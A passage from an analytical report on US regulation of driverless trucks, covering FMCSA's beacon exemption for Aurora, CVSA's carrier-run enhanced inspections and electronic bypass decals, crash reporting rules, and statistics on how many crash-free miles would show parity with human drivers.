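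OOIDA objected that Aurora's evidence did not reflect the range of weather, light, traffic and roads that trucks meet. Other groups worried about bends, hills and trailers stopped at an angle that hides the lights. FMCSA answered that the earlier studies and the trial data, together with the new conditions, showed at least equal safety. It did not extend the permission to ordinary trucks, though their drivers have the most to gain if beacons are as good as FMCSA believes, because they still have to walk out with triangles.

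### What the conditions settled

In a letter to Aurora dated 8 April 2026, FMCSA (2026) explained why its earlier reasons for refusing no longer applied. The table lists the agency's main objections, its later answers to them, and the evidence that became available between the two decisions.

| Objection in 2024 | FMCSA's later answer | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any carrier could use the exemption unannounced | Carriers give their names and certify compliance | None needed |
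| Vague description of the lights | Fixed height, colour, brightness and flash pattern | None needed |
| A power fault could put out the lights | Backup power | Aurora reported no power faults |
| No sign that software would switch the lights on | A time limit | Aurora reported that the lights worked as expected |
| No monitoring | Crash notices and regular reports | Reports from carriers using beacons |
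| Bends and hills could hide the lights | Mainly interstate routes under the waivers | None |
| Weaker response in five of eight scenarios | Rare on interstates, or too small to matter | None |
| No test of a truck without any device | Nobody knows how much triangles help | None |

FMCSA had refused partly because of how the application was drafted, and the conditions dealt with those drafting problems well. The agency now knows who uses the beacons and what they look like, and it can withdraw permission from a single carrier. By Aurora's own account, its trial also resolved the question about software.

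FMCSA's reasoning about curves is weaker. It wrote in April that scenarios with curves and crests would be much less common because the trucks would run mainly on interstates. But Aurora collected its figures on Interstate 45, so the curves and the crest where beacons drew a weaker response were the kind that the waiver allowed. Keeping the trucks off sharp rural bends is sensible, since neither study covered them, but it doesn't address those results. Cruz describes the five-year exemption as limited to each truck's validated operating conditions and mentions no separate interstate rule. If FMCSA dropped that rule, it also gave up its main answer to the concern about curves.

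The agency called the difference on the straight road immaterial because it was less than 0.4 per cent. That is fair for eight-minute runs, and FMCSA could have made the same argument in 2024.

### How much do triangles help?

In the April letter, FMCSA also acknowledged "historically unresolved questions" about whether warning devices improve traffic safety at all and, if so, by how much. The agency reasoned that, because nobody knew how safe the existing rule made the roads, it was enough that motorists noticed and responded to beacons at about the same rate as triangles.

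FMCSA had already made this admission in a research notice on 8 January 2025, 12 days after publishing the refusal. The lack of any measurement of a truck without devices had counted against the companies in December 2024, but by April 2026 they benefited from having no measurement of what triangles achieve.

The two studies are consistent with triangles doing very little or preventing many crashes. If triangles do very little, almost any beacon passes the test, because there is hardly any safety to lose. If they prevent many crashes, mostly by alerting the rare driver who is drowsy or looking at a phone, FMCSA would learn little about that driver, who is the one likely to hit the truck, from equal responses among ordinary motorists. Two seconds of extra warning might matter a great deal to such drivers, but a study of 7,000 passing vehicles would include very few of them.

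The law requires the applicant to supply the evidence of equal safety, so the refusal seems closer to its wording. Still, it seems unfair to ask a company to match a figure that the government has never produced for its own rule. Taken strictly, the refusal's reasoning could block every substitute for an old rule whose effect nobody has measured, even a better one. The 2026 approach has the opposite fault, because the less the regulator knows about a human safeguard, the easier it becomes to replace. FMCSA could have avoided both faults by granting the first waiver on condition that Aurora, whose trucks would be stopping on those roads anyway, repeat its roadside study with a no-device run and far more hours.

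The agency also changed its view on the benefit of keeping people off the shoulder. In 2024 it set that benefit aside because the request covered trucks with no driver. By October 2026, according to Cruz, it was stressing that beacons remove the need to get out into traffic. The later view seems right to me in principle, assuming a truck without the exemption would carry someone to place triangles. But supporting it requires an estimate of how often drivers are hurt while placing them, and FMCSA does not appear to have one.

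### Half a million miles and ten hours

Aurora's application included results from the first waiver, which ran from 10 October 2025 to 9 January 2026. According to FMCSA's summary, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles, and their beacons were lit for nearly ten hours in total. Aurora knew of no faults, and no truck was in a collision while stopped with its beacons on.

The mileage provides almost no evidence about whether beacons warn people, because the beacons are off while a truck is moving. It does show that the lamps and their mountings survived ordinary use, and that the trucks needed them for only about one hour in every 50,000 miles. The evidence about warning comes from the ten hours when the beacons were on, which is less than 18 minutes per truck.

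Ten hours without a crash is weak evidence because, like the 60 tyre bursts in the invented safety case, it sets only an upper limit on the crash rate, here about one crash every three hours and 20 minutes at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Nobody thinks beacons are anything like that bad, but that judgement rests on general experience of stopped trucks, which nobody has turned into a crash rate for triangles.

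To estimate the size of a useful trial, suppose that a vehicle hits a stopped truck that has triangles out once in every 10,000 hours. This rate is invented, since no agency publishes the real one. Showing with the same confidence that beacons do no worse would take about 30,000 hours of stops with beacons lit and no crashes. At Aurora's rate of stopping, that means driving 1.5 billion miles. A fleet of 200 trucks, each covering 200,000 miles a year, would need more than 37 years. Three thousand trucks would need two and a half years, so the trial could finish before the exemption expires if Aurora grows as fast as it hopes to.

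The ten-hour total also doesn't show how many stops there were or how long each one lasted. Two hundred stops of three minutes would mostly test whether the lights come on promptly, while five stops of two hours would test whether approaching traffic notices a truck that has been stopped for a while. The waiver required carriers to report the frequency, length, place and cause of these stops, but they could mark non-public information as confidential, and the published summary gives only the total. Carriers now report yearly instead of every three months, just as the fleets are due to grow.

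Even complete reports would cover only the trucks that use beacons. No rule makes ordinary carriers record how long their trucks stand on the shoulder with triangles out, so by 2031 FMCSA could know the crash rate per hour for beacons and still have no rate for triangles to compare it with. Hirschbach, which plans to buy Aurora's trucks, could log the stops of its human-driven trucks on the same routes. The agency could ask for such records from any carrier that runs both driverless and human-driven trucks.

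## Inspecting a truck that has no driver

An officer inspecting a truck at a weigh station depends on somebody in the cab. Under CVSA's enhanced inspection, the carrier's own staff instead examine the truck in the carrier's yard before the trip. Officers then let the truck bypass the weigh station if it transmits proof of a recent inspection. Because the carrier is checking its own trucks, the safety of this arrangement depends heavily on how often officers check the carrier.

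### Why officers need somebody in the cab

In September 2018 CVSA formed a working group to fit automated trucks into its inspection programme. The group checked which steps of the existing procedure a machine could perform and drew up eight options. It concluded that trucks driven by software are incompatible with roadside inspections as officers now perform them, according to *CAV & Trucking* (Sutula and Sova, 2023), a joint presentation by FMCSA and CVSA officials. A full inspection needs a driver, and even the vehicle-only inspection needs access to the cab.

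Schaefer, a CVSA official, was partly worried about the officer's safety. He wondered whether an inspector should crawl under a truck with an automated driving system to look at its brakes and suspension, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *CVSA Ponders Driverless Truck Enforcement*. He thought CVSA could develop an alternative to hands-on inspection.

The group proposed keeping the roadside inspection for trucks at Levels 1 to 3, which still have a driver, and adding a check of a dashboard light that shows whether the system is working. It chose a new programme for Levels 4 and 5. CVSA's board approved the idea in 2019 and the inspection standard in 2022. In May 2025 the board approved Operational Policy 20, which sets out how officers should treat these trucks on the road.

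The incompatibility comes partly from how the trucks are designed. With FMCSA funding, the Upper Great Plains Transportation Institute adapted open-source driving software and ran an automated truck through six scenarios, including encounters with a weigh station and with police. The results suggest that officers can inspect such a truck at the roadside. Developers could presumably build the same functions into commercial trucks, but each inspection would then delay the truck.

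### What carrier staff do before the trip

Inspectors for the enhanced programme work for the carrier or developer. Sutula and Sova describe a 40-hour course of classroom and practical training that ends in written and practical exams with a pass mark of 85 per cent. To stay certified, inspectors must conduct 32 inspections a year, attend annual training and score at least 90 per cent in another exam.

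The inspection standard has ten sections on the vehicle and one on how staff secure the load. The inspector checks much the same things as a roadside officer would, including brakes, tyres and couplings, because an automated truck has the same mechanical parts as any other.

The main difference is which defects a truck may have and still pass. After an ordinary inspection, a tractor-trailer with one defective brake out of ten may drive on, but under the enhanced standard it stays in the yard until somebody fixes the brake. The rule is looser at inspections along the route, where a truck with minor defects that don't affect safety may continue to its destination, according to the *ADS CVSA Brief*, a summary by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute.

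Before the truck enters a public road, the inspector uploads the results to CVSA's database, the Vehicle Inspection Program Repository. Each record holds every item on the checklist, the place, the weight, the odometer readings, the carrier's federal number and the names of the people who inspected the tractor and the trailer (CVSA, 2025). Naming the inspectors gives them more to lose from a careless signature. The form also asks whether the truck carries hazardous materials, although CVSA's *Enhanced Inspection Program for ADS vehicles* (2024) listed the types of load, the extra training and the place for shipping papers as questions its members were still discussing.

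CVSA treats an inspection record as valid for 24 hours after upload, and the carrier must inspect the truck again within that time. If staff check the brakes at noon but upload the record at six in the evening, it expires at six the next evening, when the brake check is 30 hours old. The database stores the time of each examination, so CVSA could spot carriers that leave long gaps between examination and upload.

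An ordinary truck that passes a full or vehicle-only inspection by an officer may get a decal valid for up to three months, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *CVSA Sets 2027 International Roadcheck Dates* (2026). A driverless truck in the enhanced programme therefore gets far more frequent checks, but from people the carrier pays.

### The signal that lets a truck pass

Ordinary trucks can already skip some weigh stations. Services such as PrePass and Drivewyze identify an approaching truck, and screening software checks its weight and its carrier's record. The driver then gets a signal in the cab to continue or pull in. CVSA adapted this system for driverless trucks and calls its version an electronic decal.

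As the truck approaches, it signals whether its driving system is engaged. If so, the screening system retrieves the latest enhanced inspection and shows it to the officers, who can let the truck pass if the record has not expired. If a person is driving, the screening system retrieves nothing and the truck goes through the same screening as any other. CVSA treats a truck that sends no signal as one with a human driver.

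That last rule is a sensible default, since most trucks will send no such signal for years. It also prevents a carrier from avoiding inspection by switching off the transmitter. But an officer who waves in a truck that sends no signal may walk up to an empty cab. The blue-green lamps that NHTSA has proposed for driverless operation would warn the officer without relying on a data link.

VTTI describes three parts to the message: the result of the enhanced inspection, a pass or fail for the driving system, and a statement that the truck is within its operating conditions. A person has examined the brakes, but the driving system issues its own pass or fail, so if it misses a fault in itself it will still report a pass. VTTI lists the inspection of driving software as an unsettled question, partly because developers want to protect their trade secrets.

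Two other electronic schemes are easy to confuse with this one. FMCSA has considered requiring every truck to broadcast a unique identification number, like an electronic number plate, which would carry no information about the driving system. CVSA's electronic inspection (Level VIII) checks a human driver's status without stopping the truck and includes no hands-on examination of the vehicle. Ordinary carriers are also moving toward electronic inspection. A service now covering five states, including California, sends officers a truck's data and its driver's hours once they select the truck for inspection, according to FleetOwner's *Fleetworthy expands automated roadside inspections to five states* (2026).

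### When officers may still stop the truck

Operational Policy 20 allows a roadside inspection of a driverless truck if the officer sees a vehicle fault that poses an imminent hazard, or if the truck breaks a traffic law or exceeds size or weight limits. When CVSA launched the programme in 2022, it planned to limit inspections on the road to imminent hazards and crashes, so the final policy gives officers more grounds to inspect. The truck must respond when an officer tries to pull it over.

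The carrier must paint its contact details on the side of the truck. An officer calls the carrier, and a company official supplies the documents a driver would have handed over. The officer records a Level IV special inspection, a category for examining particular items, and notes on the report that the vehicle was automated. After a crash, officers do a vehicle-only inspection with help from carrier staff.

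Driverless trucks need a separate weighing procedure because a truck that bypasses the station isn't weighed on its scale. The carrier weighs each axle or group of axles on a certified scale, or with an onboard system it can prove is accurate, and uploads the weights. Many stations have sensors in the road that estimate a moving truck's weight. Where these are working and calibrated, officers can compare the estimate with the uploaded weights. CVSA treats a mismatch as a reason to look more closely at the carrier, not as a violation in itself.

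Officers may also visit the sites where carriers do their enhanced inspections. They examine trucks there using the ordinary procedure and weigh them to verify the uploaded figures. If no driver is present, they record a vehicle-only inspection. The state agency that runs the federal inspection grant decides how many of these random checks to do, and agencies are supposed to work together on trucks that cross state lines.

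### A 1,000-mile run

On a hypothetical trip, a driverless truck carries a sealed trailer 1,000 miles at an average of 60 miles an hour. Normally it would arrive in under 17 hours with a single inspection, but ice closes the highway while the truck is at the carrier's hub, halfway through the trip.

| Time | Mile | What happens | Inspection record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 05:20 | 0 | An inspector examines the tractor, trailer and load, finds no defects, and weighs the truck at 76,000 pounds | None yet |
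| 06:00 | 0 | The inspector uploads the results | Valid until 06:00 Tuesday |
| 07:00 | 0 | The truck leaves with its driving system engaged | Valid |
| 10:00 | 180 | At the first weigh station, the truck signals that the system is engaged, road sensors roughly confirm the weight, and officers let it pass | Valid |
| 15:20 | 500 | The truck reaches the hub and waits for the highway to reopen | Valid |
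| Tuesday 02:00 | 500 | A second inspector examines the truck | Valid |
| 02:40 | 500 | The second inspector uploads the results | Valid until 02:40 Wednesday |
| 03:00 | 500 | The truck leaves | Valid |
| 06:30 | 710 | At the second station, the truck signals and passes on the new record | Valid |
| 09:40 | 900 | At the third station, the truck signals and passes again | Valid |
| 11:20 | 1,000 | The truck arrives, 28 hours and 20 minutes after leaving | Valid |

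If the hub had no certified inspector on duty that night, the truck would reach the second station half an hour after its only record expired and would have to pull in. Officers would then have to inspect a truck with nobody to press the brake, which is the problem the programme exists to avoid. The carrier would probably have to send somebody out. The same could happen to a careful carrier if the ice trapped its truck on the highway, since the 24 hours keep running while the truck stands still.

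If the driving system failed at mile 850, the truck would stop on the shoulder with its beacons flashing, and the carrier might send a driver to finish the trip. The system would no longer be engaged at the third station, so the screening software would ignore the inspection record, even though it was only hours old. Officers could pull the truck in for a full inspection and check the driver's licence and hours. This is reasonable, because there would be a driver to check and someone to work the controls.

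If a driverless truck's transmitter fails, the truck has to recognise the sign that orders trucks into the station, follow the ramp and stop where an officer can reach it. A developer that expects its trucks to drive past every station may be tempted to leave the ramp out of the system's operating conditions, and a radio fault would then leave the truck unable to obey the sign.

The sealed trailer in the example avoids the cargo checks that drivers of most other loads must make along the way. CVSA stressed in 2022 that its programme did not waive any regulation, so a driverless flatbed would have to stop for those checks unless FMCSA changes the rule. Even a truck with a sealed trailer would travel farther between human checks. According to FreightWaves, an automated truck could run for 20 to 22 hours a day. At 60 miles an hour, it would cover at least 1,200 miles on one inspection, about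 twice what a person could drive in a day.

### Can a carrier check its own trucks?

Ordinary trucking already relies on drivers to inspect their own trucks before each trip, but officers still find many that are unfit to drive. FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) reports that officers put 10,350 vehicles out of service, or 19 per cent of those they inspected, during CVSA's annual three-day inspection drive in May 2026. The rate the year before was 18.1 per cent, according to CVSA's *2025 Roadcheck Results* (2025). These rates don't exactly represent the average truck, because officers may pick out trucks that look neglected, and some carriers prepare for the event because they know its dates.

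The enhanced inspection should be better than a driver's. The inspector has more training in inspection than most drivers and doesn't lose driving time by doing it, and the record shows who signed. But the inspector's employer loses money when a truck fails inspection, and the inspector, unlike a driver, won't be in the truck if a missed brake defect keeps it from stopping.

The trucking industry also has doubts about self-certification. The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, welcomed the enhanced inspection in 2022. In November 2026 it called for independent certification of the electronic devices that log drivers' hours, better fraud detection, and closer oversight of the devices' suppliers (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*).

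Comparing the weight a carrier uploads with the weight measured by road sensors can catch some kinds of carelessness. A truck burns about 70 gallons of diesel in 500 miles, which lightens it by only roughly 500 pounds, so fuel use barely affects the comparison. If the sensors read 8,000 pounds more than the upload, the carrier may have added freight after the inspection, hitched up a different trailer, or reused yesterday's figures. Any of these would cast doubt on the rest of the record. A correct weight doesn't rule out a cracked rim or a brake out of adjustment.

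Only the terminal checks can catch those, and what they reveal depends on when officers come. Officers who examine a truck just after the carrier's inspector has passed it learn whether the inspector is competent and honest. If they instead examine it as it arrives from a long trip, before carrier staff have touched it, they learn what a day's driving does to a truck that left with no defects. That would also show whether 24 hours is the right interval.

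The number of visits matters too. If a carrier's staff missed a serious defect on one truck in ten, an officer who examined ten trucks at random would still have about a one in three chance of finding no defects. With 30 trucks, the chance falls to about one in 24. A state that sent officers once a year to look at a handful of trucks would learn little, and staff would quickly notice the officers in the yard. CVSA's decision to leave the number of visits to each state is a weakness. A minimum that rises with the size of the fleet would be easy to add.

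### What the inspections have found so far

In 2023 Kodiak ran a limited pilot of the programme with Drivewyze on Texas interstates. Kodiak entered the result of each enhanced inspection in Drivewyze's system, which sent a sample message to officers at participating weigh stations. FreightWaves reported about 200 tests. Getting the message from truck to officer was an obstacle at the time, and the tests showed that it could be done.

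They did not show whether the inspections kept defective trucks off the road. Neither Kodiak nor Texas appears to have published how many defects the carrier's inspectors found, or how many trucks officers later examined to check the inspectors' findings. There therefore seems to be no driverless figure to compare with the 19 per cent.

A random sample would not take long to collect. If officers examined 15 driverless trucks at random and found none that belonged out of service, that would be good evidence that the fleet was in better shape than the trucks stopped in May, because a fleet with a 19 per cent out-of-service rate would pass such a test only about 4 per cent of the time. Showing that fewer than one truck in 100 had such a fault would take about 300 clean examinations, a more suitable target for a standard that allows no defects. Driverless trucks are mostly new, so for a fair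 comparison officers should also examine human-driven trucks of similar age from well-run carriers.

Driverless trucks have one clear advantage in these statistics, because they cannot have driver faults such as false logs and missing licences. In May 2026 officers also took 3,184 drivers, or 5.8 per cent of those they inspected, off the road for such faults.

The system is now spreading beyond the pilot. In September 2026 PrePass and Kodiak announced a process that sends inspection data from Kodiak's trucks to officers, starting in Texas and Louisiana. Officers can verify the data, let the truck pass or give other instructions, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *PrePass, Kodiak Connect Driverless Trucks to Roadside Enforcement* (2026). Kodiak is preparing to start commercial driverless operations by the end of the year, according to FleetOwner's *PrePass integrates autonomous truck inspections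 with roadside screening systems* (2026). The process could therefore soon produce its first regular results.

### Sixty-eight inspectors

CVSA certified its first 20 inspectors in February 2023. It had 49 by May 2024 and 68 by June 2025, and does not appear to have published a count since. If it has kept adding about three every two months, as it did between those last two counts, the total would now be around 95.

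That is enough for today's fleets but not for the ones developers plan. At 40 minutes each, as in the invented trip above, daily inspections of Aurora's 200 trucks would take 133 hours a day if all of them ran without drivers. An inspector doing nothing else for eight hours could manage 12 trucks, so Aurora would need 17 inspectors on duty every day and about 24 on its payroll. A fleet of 3,000 trucks would need about 350 on the payroll. The true numbers would be higher, because inspectors have to be wherever the trucks stop, including hubs that see only a few trucks a night.

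Training capacity may also be limited. A speaker biography from the Transportation Research Board lists John Sova of CVSA as one of three certified instructors for the course. In January 2026, FMCSA's *Final FY25 HP Selection Project Summaries* listed a $1,083,563 grant to CVSA that includes a project to expand the programme and its training for carrier staff.

A carrier that is short of inspectors can either park its trucks or hurry the inspections, and a hurried inspection would look the same in the database as a careful one. FMCSA and CVSA could watch for hurried inspections by comparing the number each inspector uploads in a day with the time an inspection takes.

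### The carrier's score without roadside inspections

The categories of FMCSA's safety score that judge drivers already don't apply to driverless trucks. The enhanced programme would also reduce the data on maintenance, the category that should suit these trucks best.

A truck that drives past every weigh station without stopping generates no roadside inspections. The carrier's own inspection results go into CVSA's database, and CVSA doesn't describe sending them to FMCSA. That leaves terminal checks and post-crash inspections, which officers record as vehicle-only inspections and which can count towards the maintenance score. The rare stops on the road probably won't count, because FMCSA's method doesn't use Level IV inspections. FMCSA also doesn't rank a carrier on maintenance until the carrier has at least five relevant inspections in two years, so a driverless carrier in a state that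 makes few terminal checks might never get a rank. Crash reports would still reach FMCSA.

Counting the carriers' own inspections in the score would be a bad remedy, because staff would soon report fewer defects if each one worsened their employer's score. The programme works only if inspectors can fail a truck without hurting their employer's standing with the government. FMCSA would do better to base the score on the terminal checks alone and make sure there are enough of them. It could separately use CVSA's database to see whether a carrier's inspectors keep passing trucks that officers then fail.

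Screening software at weigh stations also uses the score to decide which ordinary trucks to pull in, so a poor record delays a carrier's trucks. The score would matter less for driverless carriers, whose trucks get a pass based on their latest inspection, regardless of the carrier's history. CVSA could restore the penalty by suspending the electronic decal for carriers whose trucks fail terminal checks.

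### California keeps the stop

California has not adopted the bypass for driverless trucks. They must stop at its inspection stations, where the California Highway Patrol, the state police force, can examine them.

The California Highway Patrol belongs to CVSA, whose members sign a memorandum agreeing to follow its operational policies strictly, according to *HPM 82.6 ch 3*, a chapter of the Patrol's enforcement manual. Such memoranda give Operational Policy 20 its force in most places, but they cannot override state law. No federal rule requires carriers to join the enhanced programme. CVSA's standing policy, which executive director Collin Mooney presented to the National Academies, supports limiting roadside stops only for trucks that undergo the enhanced inspection and can transmit confirmation of its completion and the state of the driving system.

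Under California's approach, an officer independent of the carrier inspects the truck, and the inspection catches faults that develop during the trip. The approach is easy to apply for now because the heavy trucks being tested there carry a safety driver who can press the brake for the officer.

When the cab is empty, officers would need either an inspection mode in the software, like the one that the Upper Great Plains researchers' track tests point towards, or a member of the carrier's staff at the station. Without either, they can check the tyres, the lights and the load, but they cannot test the brakes properly. California would then have stopped the truck for a much weaker inspection than the one it had already received in the yard.

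The two approaches would work better together. A driverless truck with a valid enhanced inspection could still pull in when an officer selects it at random, perhaps one time in 50. An inspection mode would let the officer work the brakes from outside. The carrier would lose little time, and yard staff would know that an officer might inspect any truck they approved later the same day. Officers' findings would go into the federal database, and FMCSA could rank driverless carriers on maintenance again. If only California makes these stops, though, a carrier that runs there will collect violations that an equally careless carrier in Texas will not.

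## What the road record can show so far

Inspectors can confirm in the yard that a truck's brakes work, but regulators have to judge how well its software drives from what happens on the road. Aurora appears to have the most driverless miles on public highways, but it had driven fewer than half a million by the end of June 2026. American truck drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 60 million miles. A record this short would probably look the same whether Aurora's software was safer than a human driver or considerably more dangerous.

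### Trucks, routes and who is aboard

Aurora (2026) reported nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June and 10 driverless routes across the southern states. The routes link Texas cities such as Dallas, Houston, El Paso and Laredo, and one runs west to Phoenix. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) listed 12 routes in May, probably because it included both directions between Dallas and Oklahoma City, where the trucks still ran under supervision.

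Aurora counts a trip as driverless even if an observer sits in the driver's seat, as one did for 14 months. The company covered only about 20,000 miles in its first two months, so the two weeks before the observer moved into the driver's seat can have added at most a few thousand. For the rest of the 440,000 miles, a person sat within reach of the wheel. If observers never intervene, as Aurora says, the miles are fair evidence about the software, but the company has not published a log that would let outsiders check.

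The 500,000 miles driven under the first beacon waiver, which ended in January 2026, should be interpreted with the same care. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that its driverless total passed 100,000 miles only in early October 2025, and its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) puts the total at just over 250,000 in January. Only about 150,000 of the waiver miles can therefore have been driverless, and the other 350,000 or so must have been supervised.

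| Driving | Who was in the cab | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, first two weeks of May 2025 | Nobody in front, an observer in the back on some trips | A few thousand miles |
| Aurora, mid-May 2025 to June 2026 | An observer in the driver's seat | About 430,000 miles |
| Aurora, supervised freight to April 2026 | A safety driver, ready to take over | About 4.9 million miles |
| Kodiak, oilfield trucks to September 2025 | Nobody | 5,200 hours |

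Kodiak runs trucks with nobody in the cab, but mostly away from public traffic. By the end of September 2025 it had 10 driverless trucks working for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oil wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, and Kodiak AI (2025) reported their driving in paid hours, not miles. MarketBeat's *Kodiak AI CEO* describes the Permian work as private-road deployments. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 5,200 hours would come to about 100,000 miles, and very few of them would have involved merging with cars at 65 miles an hour. By mid-2026 customers owned 35 driverless trucks, according to Kodiak AI (2026). Kodiak's trucks still carry an observer or a safety driver on the highway.

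The other developers have less to report. Bot Auto, a Houston company, ran a truck with nobody aboard on the city's public roads in July 2025. Waabi, a Canadian developer working with Volvo, had aimed to launch driverless trucks that year. Neither appears to publish a running total of driverless miles. Volvo's own autonomous-truck division uses Aurora's software and plans to start driverless runs in early 2027, according to Aurora (2026).

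Aurora's fleet is also smaller than its plans suggest. It had 109 trucks in May, but Urmson told analysts in late July that 25 were operating, presumably in driverless service. Only a handful of those were the new model, he said. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reported that Urmson expected 20 to 25 of the new trucks by the end of September. To reach the planned 200 by the end of the year, Aurora depends on Roush, the contractor that fits the system. Roush expected to be delivering 20 trucks a week by then.

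### What a company must report after a crash

The main public record of crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021, it has required manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Otherwise, a company could leave out a crash because a safety driver took the wheel just before it.

Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash, and they had to report every other collision involving an automated driving system each month. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report crashes in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They must report most other collisions monthly, and only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Nearly all of Aurora's driverless miles came after the change, so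 the record may leave out its minor collisions. But Texas police use the same $1,000 threshold for their crash reports, so comparing the trucks with human drivers is a little easier.

A report from October 2026 is one example, though it concerns a robotaxi rather than a truck. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) reproduces Waymo's account of a collision in Atlanta. The car was turning left into a one-way street when it stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way, and the pickup's trailer hit the car's side. A passenger went to hospital with what Waymo calls alleged minor injuries, which is why the company had to report the crash. The published version leaves out the day and the street names.

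Waymo wrote that account itself, and no officer has to confirm it. The order has also let companies mark some details as confidential, including the software version and whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions. Anyone can count Aurora's crashes in NHTSA's data, but the order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so calculating a crash rate requires Aurora's own figures. The order covers publicly accessible roads, so a collision on a closed oilfield road would probably never reach NHTSA.

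In their own statements, companies report their miles but are selective about crashes. Aurora reports zero "Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" in its driverless miles. That figure excludes any collision the company blames on someone else, and Aurora does not give the number of those in its shareholder letters.

### A stale command on Interstate 10

The best-known crash of an automated truck happened on 6 April 2022, when a truck belonging to the developer TuSimple swerved left on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver was aboard, and nobody was seriously hurt. The Wall Street Journal obtained the company's internal report and found that staff had re-engaged the driving system without restarting it properly. The software then carried out a left-turn command from two and a half minutes earlier, which it should have erased.

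TuSimple blamed human error, and FMCSA opened an investigation. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that a truck should never act on a command even a fraction of a second old. Their argument is stronger, because a simple check of each command's age would have prevented the crash whatever the staff did. The danger remains when the cab is empty, since remote staff may have to authorise a truck to move again after a stop.

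A month later, another tractor-trailer forced a Waymo test truck off Interstate 45 in Texas and drove on, and Waymo's safety driver went to hospital. A count of all collisions would include both crashes, but a count of those attributed to the software would leave out Waymo's, and might also leave out TuSimple's if TuSimple decided the cause.

Both companies have since left American trucking, and little of what they learned on the road is public. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the sector in the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups and research projects.

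### The arithmetic of rare crashes

If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is

*e^(−rn)*

That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a crash, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limits given earlier for tyre bursts and for hours with beacons lit use the same reasoning.

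The benchmark for driverless trucks is the fatal crash rate of trucks with human drivers. Aurora (2026) told a California commission that large-truck crashes killed 5,900 people in 2022, and NHTSA counted 5,472 deaths for 2023. Large trucks travel roughly 330 billion miles a year and are in about 1.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on average. To show that driverless trucks do no worse, a developer would need about 190 million miles without a fatal crash (3 ÷ 1.6 × 100 million).

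Aurora's 440,000 miles are less than a quarter of one per cent of that. As far as is publicly known, they included no fatal crashes, which puts the upper limit on Aurora's fatal crash rate at about 680 per 100 million miles, more than 400 times the human figure. Trucks 20 times as dangerous as human drivers would still have had about an 87 per cent chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

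It takes fewer miles to measure the rate of more common crashes. Each year, about 115,000 large trucks are in crashes that injure someone, and roughly half a million are in police-reported crashes of any kind.

| Kind of crash | Human rate per 100 million miles | Crash-free miles needed to show parity | Crashes expected from human drivers in 440,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 1.6 | 190 million | 0.007 |
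| Injury | 35 | 8.6 million | 0.15 |
| Any reported by police | 160 | 1.9 million | 0.7 |

Even in the last row, a fleet of ordinary drivers would have about a 50% chance of covering 440,000 miles without a police-reported crash. Aurora's supervised freight runs cover enough miles to be informative, because human drivers would have had about eight such crashes in 4.9 million miles. But a crash count from those miles would measure the software and the safety driver together.

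Proving that the software is as safe as a person is also harder than the table suggests. Software that was only as safe as a person would average about three fatal crashes in 190 million miles, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by having none. The chance of passing would be about 22 per cent for software twice as safe as a person and about 74 per cent for software ten times as safe. One fatal crash, even an unavoidable one, would raise the required distance to about 300 million miles. A developer whose trucks were twice as safe would have to drive about 1.25 billion miles for a four in five chance of proving that they were safer.

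Larger fleets would shorten the wait. The trucks Aurora runs for Werner, a large carrier, each average more than 4,000 miles a week, which the company projects to over 225,000 a year. At that pace, 200 trucks would cover 45 million miles a year and reach 190 million in a little over four years, while 3,000 trucks would take less than four months. Only a fleet of about that size can produce the evidence quickly, but regulators have to decide whether to allow it before they have that evidence.

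### Which human drivers to compare with

The rate of 1.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles covers all roads, but Aurora drives mostly on interstates, which are safer. Interstates carry about 40 per cent of large-truck miles and have about a quarter of fatal large-truck crashes. Their rate is therefore about one per 100 million miles, and showing parity would take 300 million miles without a fatal crash instead of 190 million.

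Counting only good weather changes the figure much less, because most fatal truck crashes happen in dry conditions. If rain, snow and fog accounted for 13 per cent of fatal crashes and 10 per cent of miles, leaving them out would lower the human rate by only about 3 per cent. Darkness probably matters more. Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that its first 20,000 miles were all in daylight and clear weather. The fair comparison for those miles is with human truckers driving in the same conditions.

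Who is to blame for a crash makes a bigger difference. A government study of serious truck crashes from the early 2000s found that the truck or its driver was the critical reason in 55 per cent of them. If Aurora counts only the collisions it attributes to its software, the human rate should include only crashes attributed to the truck or its driver. That reduces the interstate rate to about 0.55 and raises the mileage required to about 550 million miles. FMCSA already decides whether some of ordinary carriers' crashes were preventable, and it could do the same for driverless trucks so that developers don't judge their own crashes.

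Some adjustments favour the developers. Interstate 45, where Aurora started, often ranks among the deadliest highways in the country, so human truckers there may crash more often than the interstate average. Nobody appears to have published a fair benchmark, which would cover human-driven trucks of a similar age, from well-run carriers, on the same roads at the same hours.

### New software and old miles

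Aurora's system has changed repeatedly, but all these calculations treat its miles as the work of one driver. Aurora added night driving in July 2025 and a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso in October. The February 2026 release extended operation to bad weather, and in May Aurora was preparing another release for heavier rain and more complicated construction zones. It also approved driverless runs between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of the first supervised trips on that route.

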